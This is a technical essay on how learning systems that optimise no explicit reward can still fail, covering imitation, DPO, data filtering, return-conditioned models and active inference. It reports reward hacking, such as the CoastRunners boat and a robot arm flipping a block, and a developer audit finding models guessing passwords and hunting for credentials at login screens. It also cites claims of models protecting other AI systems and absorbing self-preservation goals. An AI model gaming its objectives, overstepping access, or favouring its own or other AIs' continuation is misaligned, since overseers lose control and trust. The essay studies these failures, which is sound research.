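# Failure modes of learning systems that do not optimise an explicit reward

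## Learning without a reward, and the claim to be tested

Training adjusts a machine-learning system's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds to an input, until some measured quantity is small or large enough. In reinforcement learning, that quantity is a reward, a score of what happened after the system acted. Many systems learn without anyone writing such a score. They copy recorded human actions, predict the next word of a text, fit people's choices between two answers, or act to bring about observations that their designers built in as expected.

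Systems that learn from a reward can fail in a well-known way, by earning the score without doing the job. It is nearly true that a system that only imitates cannot fail like this. A stronger claim, which needs much more support, is that designers of systems without a reward no longer face the difficulty of saying what they want.

### Loss and reward

A loss is a number that training makes small, usually a measure of mismatch between the system's outputs and fixed data. For a system that predicts text, the usual choice is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. If it gave that word a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.11; if it gave 0.01, the loss is about 4.6. Over n recorded pairs of an input x and an output y, a model with parameters θ has the average loss

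L(θ) = −(1/n) · Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ; θ)

An explicit reward is a written or separately learned score of the outcomes of a system's own actions, which training makes large. Call one run of the system τ and the score of that run R(τ). Training then raises the average score over all the runs that might happen:

J(θ) = Σ P(τ; θ) · R(τ)

In L, θ affects only the system's answers, because the inputs and recorded outputs are fixed, whereas in J it also affects which runs happen. Training can therefore raise J by steering the system into situations where a high score is easy to get, but it cannot improve L this way. Developers make this distinction in practice. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a recipe for training an open language model, uses a reward in one stage so that the training signal acts on the model's own outputs rather than on a fixed set of preferences.

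The claim about reward-free systems depends on whether the score responds to events that the system's own actions bring about. Terminology can hide this. Rudner and Toner (2021), in the policy brief *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, treat "loss function" and "reward function" as roughly equivalent terms that differ in whether the designer wants the number low or high. That is fair for many purposes, since a minus sign turns one into the other, but the claim does not depend on the sign.

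### The specification problem

The specification problem is the difficulty of stating what one wants so that a system trained on the statement does what one meant. The standard example is a boat race from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), in which researchers trained an agent to play the video game CoastRunners. Most people would say the point of the game is to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress round the course. The researchers assumed the score would be a good enough measure of racing.

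The trained boat turned in circles in an isolated lagoon, knocking over the same three targets and timing each lap to arrive just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but on average it scored 20% more than human players.

Specification gaming means satisfying the letter of an objective while missing its purpose. When the objective is a reward, this is usually called reward hacking. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) collected around 60 examples in *Specification gaming*. In one, the designers wanted a robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one, and rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over, which raised that face without stacking the block. The learning algorithm had worked well, since it found a way to earn the reward it was given. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues also warn that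 a better algorithm can make the problem worse, because it may find an intricate loophole that a weaker one would miss.

In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) made the idea precise by building small grid worlds. Each has a reward R, which the agent observes, and a hidden performance function R*, which captures what the designers want. They call cases where R and R* differ specification problems. In one grid, the agent must cross a tile that halts it half the time, and a button elsewhere disables the halting. Pressing the button earns the most reward, but the designers want the agent to leave it alone. The two learning algorithms they tried became good at R but did poorly on R*.

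Their definition is about rewards, but it also applies to a loss if we ask whether a low L goes with a high R*. Rudner and Toner already describe next-word prediction as a powerful but imperfect proxy for the designer's goal of sensible responses.

Failures like the boat race still occur. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, audited the environments in which it trains its models to operate a computer, and reported the results in its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1. Around half of the environments rewarded hacking or left openings for it. Some tasks began at a login screen but supplied no password, so training favoured guessing one. When Anthropic put login screens into other environments, every Claude model it had released looked for credentials every time. Successful cheating can also be rare. In a large family of coding environments, it earned a reward in about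 0.06% of Mythos 5.1's training episodes. Anthropic withdrew the faulty computer-use environments from later runs until it could improve them.

OpenAI's post on the boat race proposed several remedies, including learning from demonstrations instead of a written reward. Most people would finish the course, so a system that imitates them should finish it too. Circling in the lagoon raised J, but it would also raise L when compared with recordings of people racing, so training, which lowers L, would discourage it. This argument is sound, and it is why people hope imitation avoids the specification problem.

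### Ways of learning, and where the intent goes

Without a reward, the designer must still specify what the system should learn, and the way to do this varies from method to method.

| Way of learning | What it fits | Where human intent enters |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised prediction | Labels on fixed inputs, such as diagnoses on scans | The choice of inputs and the labels |
| Self-supervised prediction | A missing or following part of the data, such as the next word | The choice of data, and whatever its writers were trying to do |
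| Behaviour cloning | A demonstrator's next action in each recorded situation | The choice of demonstrator and of situations to record |
| Preference pairs | Which of two answers a judge preferred | The judges, and their instructions |
| Prior preferences | A model of the world, which the system uses to choose actions that lead to "expected" observations | The expectations that designers build in |
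| Curiosity | A model of the world, improved by seeking out what it predicts badly | The choice of what the system observes and tries to predict |
| Novelty search | No fixed target; the search keeps candidates that behave unlike earlier ones | The features by which two behaviours count as different |

Behaviour cloning is the simplest form of imitation learning. It uses supervised learning to predict what the demonstrator (the person or system whose behaviour was recorded) did next. Behaviour cloning and the two kinds of prediction are the clearest cases of learning without a reward, since they have fixed data and a loss. The other rows are less clear. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without fitting a separate reward model, but the pairs still reflect somebody's ranking. Systems that run on prior preferences or curiosity act in the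 world and choose actions using a number computed from what follows. They have no reward in the sense that nobody scored the task, but they still have something to pursue.

Whole products are even harder to classify as learning with or without a reward, because they combine several training stages. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes a typical open recipe for training a language model after it has learned to predict text: supervised training on example responses, then DPO, then reinforcement learning in which a fixed rule checks answers to mathematics problems and other tasks. The leading commercial models also combine stages. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes training on diverse datasets and also reinforcement learning for the company's reasoning models. Anthropic's system card describes pretraining and then post-training, with reinforcement learning in the production pipeline.

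So "it has no reward" usually describes one stage of a product's training rather than all of it. A supplier can use only imitation to fine-tune a model that was already trained with reinforcement learning, so a buyer has to ask about every stage, including those that happened at another company.

### Three positions

Some researchers hold that removing the reward removes all or most of the problem. In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), the research organisation FAR AI argues that imitation is less risky because training only pushes the system to match a set of demonstrations. The nearest thing to reward hacking would be overfitting, or fitting the quirks of the training examples, which the essay calls "relatively benign". Imitation still leaves some risk that the trained system develops objectives of its own. Rudner and Toner say that learning from demonstrations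 circumvents specification problems, though only for tasks that people can demonstrate. Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, defend the narrower claim that advanced imitators of humans would probably not cause human extinction.

On a second view the problem moves into the data. Rudner and Toner supply the best small example themselves. Amazon developed a tool that rated job applicants' résumés from one to five stars, and trained it on the résumés of people the company had hired before. The tool gave lower ratings to résumés with words such as "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". It had found no loophole. It had learned the pattern in Amazon's past hiring, and the pattern was not what Amazon wanted. (How far Amazon used the tool in practice is unclear.)

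The same worry applies on a much larger scale to models trained on text. According to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), we should expect a model that learns to continue human writing to absorb malicious behaviour and the full range of human goals, including self-preservation. *AI Safety* (2026) suggests imitated human drives as a possible explanation for why models break safety rules to protect other AI systems. This explanation is uncertain because leading models have also been trained with reinforcement learning, and the behaviour alone does not show which stage of training produced it.

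The third position is that leaving out the reward helps only if developers design training so that the effects of deploying an output never influence which model is selected. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, call this consequence-invariant training, and their Scientist AI proposal builds on it. It is a stricter condition than having no reward function. Suppose a team fits five models to the same fixed data, tries all five on customers, and keeps the one that made the fewest errors in use. The code contains no reward, but the team has still selected a model based on the consequences of deploying it, which Bengio and colleagues rule out.

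### Three questions in one claim

These positions conflict less than they appear to, because "it has no reward, so it escapes the specification problem" runs three questions together.

Whether a system can game its training signal depends on whether it could have improved its score by changing what happened around it. A system trained purely by behaviour cloning on fixed data could not have done so, and FAR AI's essay is persuasive on that point.

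Amazon's tool had nothing to game, but it still failed to do what its designers meant. A loss measures agreement with the data, so a system can achieve a low loss and inherit every way the data differ from what the designers wanted.

Can anyone put an upper limit on how often the system fails under stated conditions, and support it with a proof or statistical evidence? Stating good intentions correctly does not provide such a bound. In some of the grid worlds that Leike and colleagues built, the visible reward and the hidden performance measure were identical, so the specification was perfect by construction, but their two algorithms still struggled to reach the best possible score.

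### A hospital considers an offer

Suppose a supplier offers a hospital software that handles patients' messages. At each step the software reads the exchange so far and then, as a nurse might, asks a question, gives advice, books an appointment or calls a doctor. The supplier trained it by behaviour cloning on 50 million recorded decisions, from a million cases of 50 steps each that nurses had handled. On held-out cases, which were not used in training, the software disagrees with the nurse on 0.2% of steps, or one in 500. The supplier also points out that the software has no reward to game.

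If no stage of this software's training used an explicit reward, that has some benefit. A reinforcement learner that earned a point for each closed case might learn to close cases early, but this software's training would have favoured doing so only if the nurses closed cases early themselves.

But the hospital wants to know how often patients will fail to get the right care. The million cases record what nurses did, sometimes when they were short of staff, and this was not always what they should have done. In the 0.2%, a harmless change in the order of two questions counts the same as a missed heart attack. The supplier also measured it on conversations that nurses led from start to finish, whereas the software will lead them after the purchase.

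Before relying on the supplier's assurance, the hospital would need to check the following, in this order:

1. What training still selects for. Someone may have ranked answers or discarded cases that ended badly, and a system driven by built-in expectations, curiosity or novelty has pressures of its own.
2. Whether the data settle the behaviour, or several different rules fit the nurses' records equally well and part ways on new patients.
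3. How errors grow over 50 steps once the software's own replies shape the conversation, and how often even a good predictor must be wrong.
4. Whether its predictions change what they predict, for instance when a low estimate of urgency delays a patient's care.
5. What the examples teach that nobody meant them to teach.
6. Whether a system trained only to imitate or predict could come to pursue goals.
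7. What anyone can prove about its safety, under which assumptions, and how low a failure rate testing can establish.

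## Preference pairs and filtered examples as implicit rewards

A training method can contain a reward that nobody wrote down. Training makes some answers more probable and others less, and the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability after training and its probability before works like a score for that answer. Any training can be described this way after the fact, so the score is informative only if we can say where it comes from. In preference training it comes from judges' choices, and in filtering from whatever decided which examples to keep.

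### From a reward to the DPO loss

The older way to train on preferences has two stages and goes by the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and developers fit a reward model that gives each answer a number agreeing with those choices. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to earn high numbers. Developers also add a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the language model as it stood before this stage. (The penalty limits drift, but it cannot rule out harmful behaviour to which the reference model already gives some probability.)

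Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to reach the same goal without a separate reward model. Fix one prompt. Let π(y) be the probability that the model gives to answer y, π_ref(y) the probability under the reference model, and r(y) the reward. RLHF tries to make this as large as possible:

Σ π(y) · r(y) − β · Σ π(y) · log[π(y) / π_ref(y)]

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models agree and grows as their distributions differ more. The coefficient β sets how strongly the objective penalises differences from the reference model.

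Dividing by −β turns this into a quantity to make small:

Σ π(y) · { log[π(y) / π_ref(y)] − r(y)/β }

Now define a new model,

π\*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) over all possible answers, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting π\* into the previous line gives the KL divergence of π from π\*, minus log Z. Z does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never below zero, so the best choice is π = π\*. The ideal model is the reference model with each answer's probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward.

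Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the model:

r(y) = β · log[π\*(y) / π_ref(y)] + β · log Z

The last ingredient is the Bradley–Terry model of how people choose. It puts the chance that a judge prefers answer y_w to answer y_l at σ(r(y_w) − r(y_l)), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)). Equal rewards mean a 50% chance. Only the difference in rewards matters, so the term with Z cancels, which is convenient because nobody can sum over every possible answer. Putting the model in training, π_θ, in place of π\* and taking the negative logarithm of the judge's actual choice gives the DPO loss for one pair:

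L = −log σ( β · log[π_θ(y_w) / π_ref(y_w)] − β · log[π_θ(y_l) / π_ref(y_l)] )

The log-probability ratio, multiplied by β, now replaces the reward. Rafailov and colleagues also proved that, if the reference model gives every answer nonzero probability, this form can express any reward function up to a term that depends only on the prompt. Anyone who has both models can therefore compute the implicit reward of any answer.

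This still differs from the boat race, because basic DPO trains on a fixed set of pairs and never scores a new output. The problems come from answers that no judge compared.

### How the loss can improve while the good answer gets rarer

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and judges preferred the first to the second but never saw the third. Let β = 0.1, the default in the original DPO paper.

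| Answer | Probability before | Probability after | Implicit reward after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | 0.30 | 0.10 | −0.11 |
| Dispreferred | 0.30 | 0.01 | −0.34 |
| Never judged | 0.40 | 0.89 | +0.08 |

Before training, both log ratios are zero and the loss is −log σ(0) = 0.693. After training, the preferred answer is ten times as likely as the dispreferred one, so the difference between the log ratios is log 10, or 2.30. Multiplying by β gives 0.23, and the loss is −log σ(0.23) = 0.585. The loss has fallen, but the model gives the preferred answer a third as often as before, and the answer with the highest implicit reward is one that nobody judged.

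A model with probabilities of 0.545, 0.055 and 0.40 would have the same loss, because the ratio between the first two is again ten to one. The developers presumably wanted this distribution. The loss fixes the ratio within the pair but not where the rest of the probability goes.

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for the fall in the preferred answer's probability. They produced it in very small experiments, running DPO on one prompt at a time. Each prompt asked the model whether it agreed with a statement, and the answer was a single token (a word or piece of a word). When they trained the small open model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes" lowered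 the probability of "Sure" from 0.98 to 0.39 and raised the probabilities of "No" and "Never".

The cause is geometric. A language model represents the text so far as a list of numbers, and each token has its own list. The better a token's list lines up with the text's, the higher the token's score and the more likely the token is. Training on a preference pair moves the text's list in the direction of the preferred token's list minus the other token's. Suppose "No" is preferred to "Never", and "No" is (1, 0.5), "Never" is (1.5, −0.5) and "Yes" is (−1, 0.5), where the first number stands for something like negation. "No" minus "Never" is (−0.5, 1). A step in that direction changes the score of "No" by 0, of "Never" by −1.25 and of "Yes" by +1. The gap between "No" and "Never" widens, which lowers the loss. But "Never" has a larger negation value than "No", so the step also moves the text's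 list away from negation, which helps raise the score of "Yes".

The same thing happened when Razin and colleagues tried to make models safer. They had Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct each write two replies to every unsafe request in a test collection, marked refusals as preferred, and trained each model with DPO on its own replies. The models were already fairly cautious, so for over 70% of requests both replies were refusals, and a reward model chose which one to mark as preferred. On the training requests, Gemma's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. The rates fell similarly on held-out requests. Nothing in the data rewarded compliance, so the usual trade-off between safety and helpfulness cannot explain these drops.

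Two fixes worked. One adds an ordinary imitation term to the loss, which directly raises the probability of preferred answers. The other measures how similar the model's internal representations of the two answers in each pair are, and drops the pairs that are too similar. Keeping only the least similar 5% of pairs raised refusal rates more than the imitation term did, and keeping up to 15% worked about as well. Refusal rates fell again when more pairs were kept, so using this filter means discarding most of the data.

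Displacement is often harmless because the probability may move to a rewording of the preferred answer. DPO has improved many models, and a drop in the preferred answer's probability does not by itself mean that training has failed.

### Over-optimisation without a reward model

In RLHF, optimising too far against a learned reward eventually makes answers worse even as the reward keeps rising. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using one reward model in place of human judges and a second, imperfect one trained on its labels. DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, so one might expect it to avoid this failure.

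It was not, in the experiments of Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two relatives, IPO and SLiC, at seven settings of β. GPT-4 judged how often each model's summary beat the one in the dataset. As models moved further from the reference, this win rate rose and then fell. With a loose penalty, most runs were at their best after a quarter of one pass through the data and got worse from there. A curve that Gao and colleagues had fitted to RLHF also fitted these win rates:

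win rate ≈ d · (a − b · log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the reference model, and a and b are fitted constants.

Part of the decline came from length, since DPO exaggerates judges' preference for longer answers. But correcting for length did not remove the hump, and may have made it worse. The training loss was not strongly related to the win rate, so it gave little warning of the decline. Larger models held up better, and the 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. These models are small by today's standards, and another language model judged the answers, so the numbers should not be applied to current systems, though the explanation depends less on model size.

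Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to how weakly the preference pairs constrain the model's probabilities. Suppose one judge preferred answer 1 to answer 2, another preferred answer 2 to answer 1, and a third answer never came up. If the reference model gives the first two answers equal probability, the DPO loss is lowest whenever the trained model does too. The trained model could give each a probability of one half, or give both almost none and put nearly all the probability on the third answer. In RLHF, the reward model at least scores unseen answers when the language model produces them, though possibly wrongly, whereas offline DPO collects no such scores.

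### When DPO and RLHF part ways

The derivation above made the two methods look equivalent. Three later analyses found different places where the equivalence breaks.

One problem is that setting π = π\* assumes the model can represent any set of probabilities, which real networks cannot do. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO then settles on the nearest implicit reward the network can represent, and that which reward is nearest depends on how often each pair was compared.

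Their example has three answers with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The model has one adjustable number, θ, and gives the answers probabilities in proportion to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. It starts at θ = 0, where all three are equally likely and the average reward is 2. Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between answers 1 and 3. Judges rightly tend to prefer answer 1, so training increases θ to make it more likely relative to answer 3, but this also makes answer 2 less likely. At θ = 0.5 the probabilities are about 0.51, 0.19 and 0.31, and the average reward is 1.88. The best answer is now the least likely, even though the judges made no systematic mistake, the data were unlimited and the optimisation was exact. If most comparisons had been between answers 1 and 2, training would have lowered θ and raised the average reward. RLHF with an accurately learned reward would have raised it in either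 case.

The repair, AuxDPO, gives each answer in the data an extra adjustable number, which accounts for the part of the reward that the network cannot represent. Gopalan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on a general preference dataset and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard questions from many subjects. The model answered 25.4% of the questions correctly before training, 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO.

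Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, look instead at the reference model. For one pair, let δ be the logarithm of how many times likelier the better answer is than the worse one. The RLHF optimum has

δ\* = δ_ref + [r(y_w) − r(y_l)] / β

If the reference model makes the worse answer 100 times likelier, δ_ref is about −4.6. A reward difference of 0.2 with β = 0.1 adds 2, so δ\* at the RLHF optimum is about −2.6, which still favours the worse answer by about 14 to 1. With one preference label for the pair, the DPO loss keeps falling as δ rises and has no minimum, so DPO does not stop at the RLHF optimum. Yang and colleagues prove that the two methods share an objective only when δ\* is positive for every pair, and find that it is not positive for 45.5% of pairs with Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

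The divergence in the theorem depends on all the verdicts on a pair going the same way. If many people judge the same pair and split in the proportions that Bradley–Terry predicts, the DPO loss has its minimum at exactly δ\*, whatever the reference model. The practical danger is that training stops partway. Moving the odds from 100 to 1 against the better answer to 5 to 1 against it lowers the loss from 0.693 to 0.555, a bigger improvement than in the table above, but the model still usually gives the worse answer.

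Constrained preference optimisation, the proposed repair, requires an extra margin before a pair counts as learned. On Arena-Hard, a test of difficult user requests, it scored 32.6% against 28.9% for DPO. The gain was much larger when the reference model had been deliberately spoiled by training it on rejected answers from a fifth of the data. In that case, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, which compares a model's answers with GPT-4's, was 27.6% against 17.2% for DPO.

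*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (Im, Danieli and colleagues, 2026) attributes the remaining trouble to the cancelling of Z, which leaves nothing in the loss to keep the pair's total probability steady. The paper adds a penalty on the squared logarithm of the factor by which that total changes, using length-adjusted probabilities. In the three-answer table, the pair's total fell from 0.60 to 0.11, which would incur a large penalty. The alternative with 0.545 and 0.055 keeps the total at 0.60 and would incur none.

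Results varied by model. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the penalty raised DPO's length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 21.7% to 25.0% and turned an average loss of 3.3 points on general benchmarks into a gain of 3.0. It slightly lowered the Llama win rate of SimPO, a method without a reference model. On OLMo-7B, it raised SimPO's raw win rate from 3.7% to 10.0% but increased the average loss on the general benchmarks from 0.7 points to 4.8. Im and colleagues also found that a few outlier tokens account for much of the displacement, which helps explain why answers can improve while their measured probability falls.

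Another option is to collect new comparisons during training. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) analyses a form of DPO in which the model updated in each round writes the next answers to be judged. If choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, the model class contains the target and each batch is large enough, the error shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. Methods limited to pairs from the original model converge much more slowly.

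Collecting fresh comparisons during training gets previously unjudged answers judged, but it brings back the feedback loop that offline training avoided. The judge now compares the model's own outputs, so an answer that fools the judge can win and become more probable in the next round. This makes the judge very close to an explicit reward, because training now favours whatever answers it prefers.

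### Filtering and choosing models

Suppose the hospital's supplier had removed every case that ended in a complaint before cloning the nurses. The supplier could still describe the training as pure imitation. A model that fits the remaining records perfectly has

π_new(y) = π_old(y) · P(keep | y) / P(keep)

where P(keep | y) is the chance that an example with behaviour y survives the filter. This has the same shape as the formula for π\*, with β = 1 and a reward of log P(keep | y). Cloning filtered examples therefore gives the same result as reinforcement learning with that reward and a penalty for leaving the unfiltered data.

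One round of filtering has a mild effect. If a filter keeps a fraction p of the examples, no behaviour can become more than 1/p times as common, and a behaviour that never occurred stays absent. But suppose nurses closed 20% of cases too early, and the filter passed 90% of those cases but only 60% of the careful ones, perhaps because short conversations leave less to complain about. After one round, early closing rises to 27%. If the supplier then lets the software handle cases, filters them the same way and trains again, the share reaches 36% after the second round and 65% after the fifth. Each round multiplies the odds of early closing by 1.5, so repeated filtering is like dividing β by the number of rounds.

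Once the software produces the examples, the filter can also meet behaviour that no nurse ever showed, and anything that gets past it becomes training data. That is specification gaming, even if every training step only lowers an imitation loss. (Examples that passed by cheating can also teach more than the particular trick.)

Sampling n answers and keeping the one with the best score is also a form of filtering. Gao and colleagues studied it alongside reinforcement learning as another way to over-optimise an imperfect score. It can make an answer at most n times as likely, so n measures the strength of the optimisation.

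Choosing among finished models is the same operation on a larger scale. If a team trains 100 versions and releases the one with the best benchmark score, it has selected for that score, even though the score was never part of a loss. A flaw that appears in one version in 1,000 could then appear in as many as one release in 10 if it raises the score. Most teams make choices like this. Im and colleagues, for instance, picked their training settings by win rate on the first version of AlpacaEval, and rightly advise readers to treat those scores as validation results.

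Developers can still discard bad examples and choose carefully which model to release, but they have to examine any selection on a score as they would a reward, by asking what else could produce a high score. If the score came from real customers, the training is also no longer consequence-invariant.

### Asking for a high return

Some systems learn from records that include a score, but take the score as an input instead of optimising it. The best-known is the Decision Transformer (2021), a sequence model trained on logged runs of an agent. At each step, it takes the situation and the return (the total reward from that point to the end of the run) and learns to predict the action the agent took. This is behaviour cloning with the return as an extra input. In use, an operator enters a high return, and the model produces the actions that went with such returns in the records.

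This works well if each action always has the same result, because a run with a high return must then have contained good actions. If results depend partly on chance, the high return may only have been luck.

Suppose a model is trained on records containing equal numbers of two bets. The safe bet always pays £50, while the risky one pays £100 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing. An operator who wants the best result asks the model for £100. Every run that earned £100 chose the risky bet, so the model chooses it every time and earns £10 on average, a fifth of what the safe bet would have paid. More data would not change this choice, because the model is correct in predicting that a run that earned £100 chose the risky bet.

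The filtering formula explains the mistake. Asking for £100 is equivalent to keeping only the runs that earned £100, so the implicit reward is the logarithm of the chance of earning exactly £100, but the operator wanted a high average payout. Asking for £50 would have produced the safe bet every time, but the operator would have to know in advance which returns reflect skill. It is better to label each choice with its average payout, £50 or £10, instead of the payout in that run. Asking for the highest label then produces the safe bet.

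(Active inference agents, which act to bring about expected observations, also pursue the logarithm of a probability, though there the designers choose the probability directly.)

Removing cases that ended badly can have the same effect on the hospital's software. When a nurse tells a patient with chest pain to wait until morning, the patient often comes to no harm. If the supplier keeps only cases that closed without a hospital visit, that risky advice stays in the training data, while every case in which a nurse rightly called an ambulance is removed.

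## Agents driven by prior preferences, curiosity or novelty

Active inference (the framework behind prior preferences), curiosity and novelty search do not use a task score, but their objectives depend on the results of the agent's own actions. The agent can therefore game these objectives, whereas a behaviour cloner cannot game its loss.

### Acting to make predictions come true

Active inference began as a theory of the brain, and engineers now also use it to build artificial agents. Such an agent has a probabilistic model of how hidden states of the world cause its observations. When its observations differ from what the model predicts, the agent can revise its beliefs or act to make the world fit them.

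An active inference agent's goals are part of its model. *Active Inference and Human-Computer Interaction* (Murray-Smith, Williamson and Stein, 2024) describes a "preference prior", a probability distribution over the states the agent should be in. A "surprising" state is then both unexpected and undesirable. For a person, a body temperature of 35°C is surprising in this sense.

To choose between actions, the agent calculates an expected free energy for each and favours low values. Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues (2024), in *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents*, divide this quantity into risk and ambiguity. Let q(s) be the probability that action a leads to state s, p\*(s) the preferred probability of that state, and H(o | s) the entropy, or uncertainty, of the observation in that state. Then

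G(a) = Σ q(s) · log[q(s) / p\*(s)] + Σ q(s) · H(o | s)

The first sum is the risk, the KL divergence of the predicted states from the preferred ones. The second is the ambiguity, which is high when observations reveal little about the state.

Suppose the hospital's software worked this way and had to choose whether to follow up a patient by telephone or by letter. Its designers set the preferred probability of recovery at 0.95. It predicts recovery with probability 0.80 after a call and 0.85 after a letter. How well or ill patients sound on the telephone matches their true state 90% of the time. Patients answer a letter half the time, whether they are well or ill.

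| | Call | Letter |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.140 | 0.070 |
| Ambiguity | 0.325 | 0.693 |
| Expected free energy | 0.465 | 0.763 |

The software calls. It accepts a slightly lower chance of recovery in order to find out how the patient is doing.

### The preference is a design choice

Expanding the logarithm shows how close this is to a reward:

G(a) = −Σ q(s) · log p\*(s) − H(q) + ambiguity

If we treat log p\*(s) as the reward for state s, the first term is the negative of the average reward. H(q) is the uncertainty about which state will follow. When each action has only one possible result and the agent can see the state, the last two terms are zero, so minimising G is the same as maximising the reward. Sajid, Ball and Friston (2019) note in *Active inference* that adding the same constant to every log-preference makes no difference, and the same is true of rewards in a choice like this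 one.

Otherwise the two can disagree, as in the example, where the reward alone would favour the letter. The designers could make the agent choose the letter by setting p\* proportional to exp(β · r(s)), where r is the reward, and increasing β until the reward term outweighs the others. Here the agent switches to the letter once it prefers recovery by more than about 7,400 to 1, up from the original 19 to 1. Multiplying every reward by ten would not change what an ordinary reward maximiser does, but it can change what an active inference agent does, so the designers have to get the strength of a preference right as well as its direction.

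In *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025) tested how much the choice of preferences matters. Their agents had to cross a 3 × 3 grid from one corner to the opposite one in four moves, without knowing at first where each move led. Of the 256 possible plans, six reached the goal. A hard preference put nearly all the probability on one square, while a soft one spread it according to how near each square was to the goal. Some agents also had "goal shaping", a separate preference for each step that marked out a route. They trained ten agents of each kind for 200 episodes.

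With hard preferences and shaping, all ten agents reached the goal in every episode from the eighth onwards. Agents with soft, shaped preferences learned more slowly and still failed occasionally. Without shaping, success collapsed at around episode 50 and then recovered, with at least 60% of agents reaching the goal in most episodes. Soft preferences did slightly better than hard ones without shaping. The unshaped agents also found all six routes, which might help them if one became blocked.

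These failures occur because the agent can prefer an untried plan to one it knows will work. Suppose a hard preference gives the goal square probability 0.92 and each of the other eight squares 0.01. A plan that the agent knows will succeed spends three steps on other squares, at a risk of 4.6 each, and one on the goal, at a risk of 0.08, for a total of 13.9. If the agent has no idea where an untried plan leads and spreads its prediction evenly over the grid, the risk is 1.9 per step, or 7.6 over four steps. The untried plan has the lower risk because an even distribution is closer to the preferred distribution than one concentrated on the wrong square is.

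Torresan and colleagues saw this happen. Another part of the calculation penalised unfamiliar plans, but not always enough to prevent it. Most episodes still succeeded because the agents combined the actions from all their plans at each move instead of following the most probable plan.

### Does the framework make agents cautious?

Da Costa and colleagues think active inference could help produce safe agents. They describe expected free energy as a conservative bound on expected utility plus the information an agent expects to gain, and they sketch agents that act cautiously to avoid harming others. The telephone call partly supports their view, because the software gave up some expected benefit to avoid losing sight of the patient.

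That caution depends on the preference, though. Suppose the designers had instead set the preferred probability of "case closed by tonight" at 0.99. Closing the case at once has a certain and visible result, so its ambiguity is zero and its risk is 0.01. Passing the case to a doctor leaves a 70% chance that it will still be open tonight, so its risk is 2.6. The software therefore closes the case, and adding more weight to risk would favour closing it even more.

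Da Costa and colleagues propose that agents should infer people's preferences and act to fulfil them. Designers would then not have to write preferences by hand, but the agent would depend on inferring the right ones from what people do.

A preference can also cause failure by being too abstract. *Free Energy Projective Simulation (FEPS)* (2024) considers an agent that prefers whatever its model predicts with certainty. Such an agent would stay in the part of its environment that surprised it least. The paper proposes adjusting a scaling parameter so that the agent instead chooses actions that improve its model.

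### The dark room

Critics had already raised this problem against active inference as a theory of living things. If the brain aims to minimise surprise, people should find a dark, silent room and stay there. Hunger would not obviously drive them out. Sun and Firestone (2020), in *The Dark Room Problem*, point out that someone lying in the dark can easily predict growing hunger followed by death, so neither has to produce any prediction error.

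Thornton, Friston and Clark published a reply in 2012, written as a conversation between an information theorist, a physicist and a philosopher. Friston, the physicist, argues that surprise depends on the agent's model. A dark room has low entropy, but a creature whose model predicts light and activity will find the room surprising and leave. Animals that live in caves have models that predict caves.

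Prior preferences can explain why people leave the dark room, but they could explain any other behaviour too. Sun and Firestone ask why people dance, and the explanation under the theory would be that they predict they will not stay still. Thornton raises a similar worry in the conversation. He argues that if the agent can have any model, the principle is true by definition, and if it can have none, the principle implies that the agent should stay in the dark room. Friston accepts the tautology and compares it to the one in natural selection.

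*Curious Inferences* (Seth, Millidge and colleagues, 2020) offers a second, more substantive reply, arguing that an agent planning far ahead should seek information now because a better model will reduce its errors later. Expected free energy includes a term for this information-seeking, and models built on it make testable predictions, for instance about eye movements. But the term shrinks as the agent learns, so once the agent knows its surroundings well, its preferences have to keep it out of the dark room.

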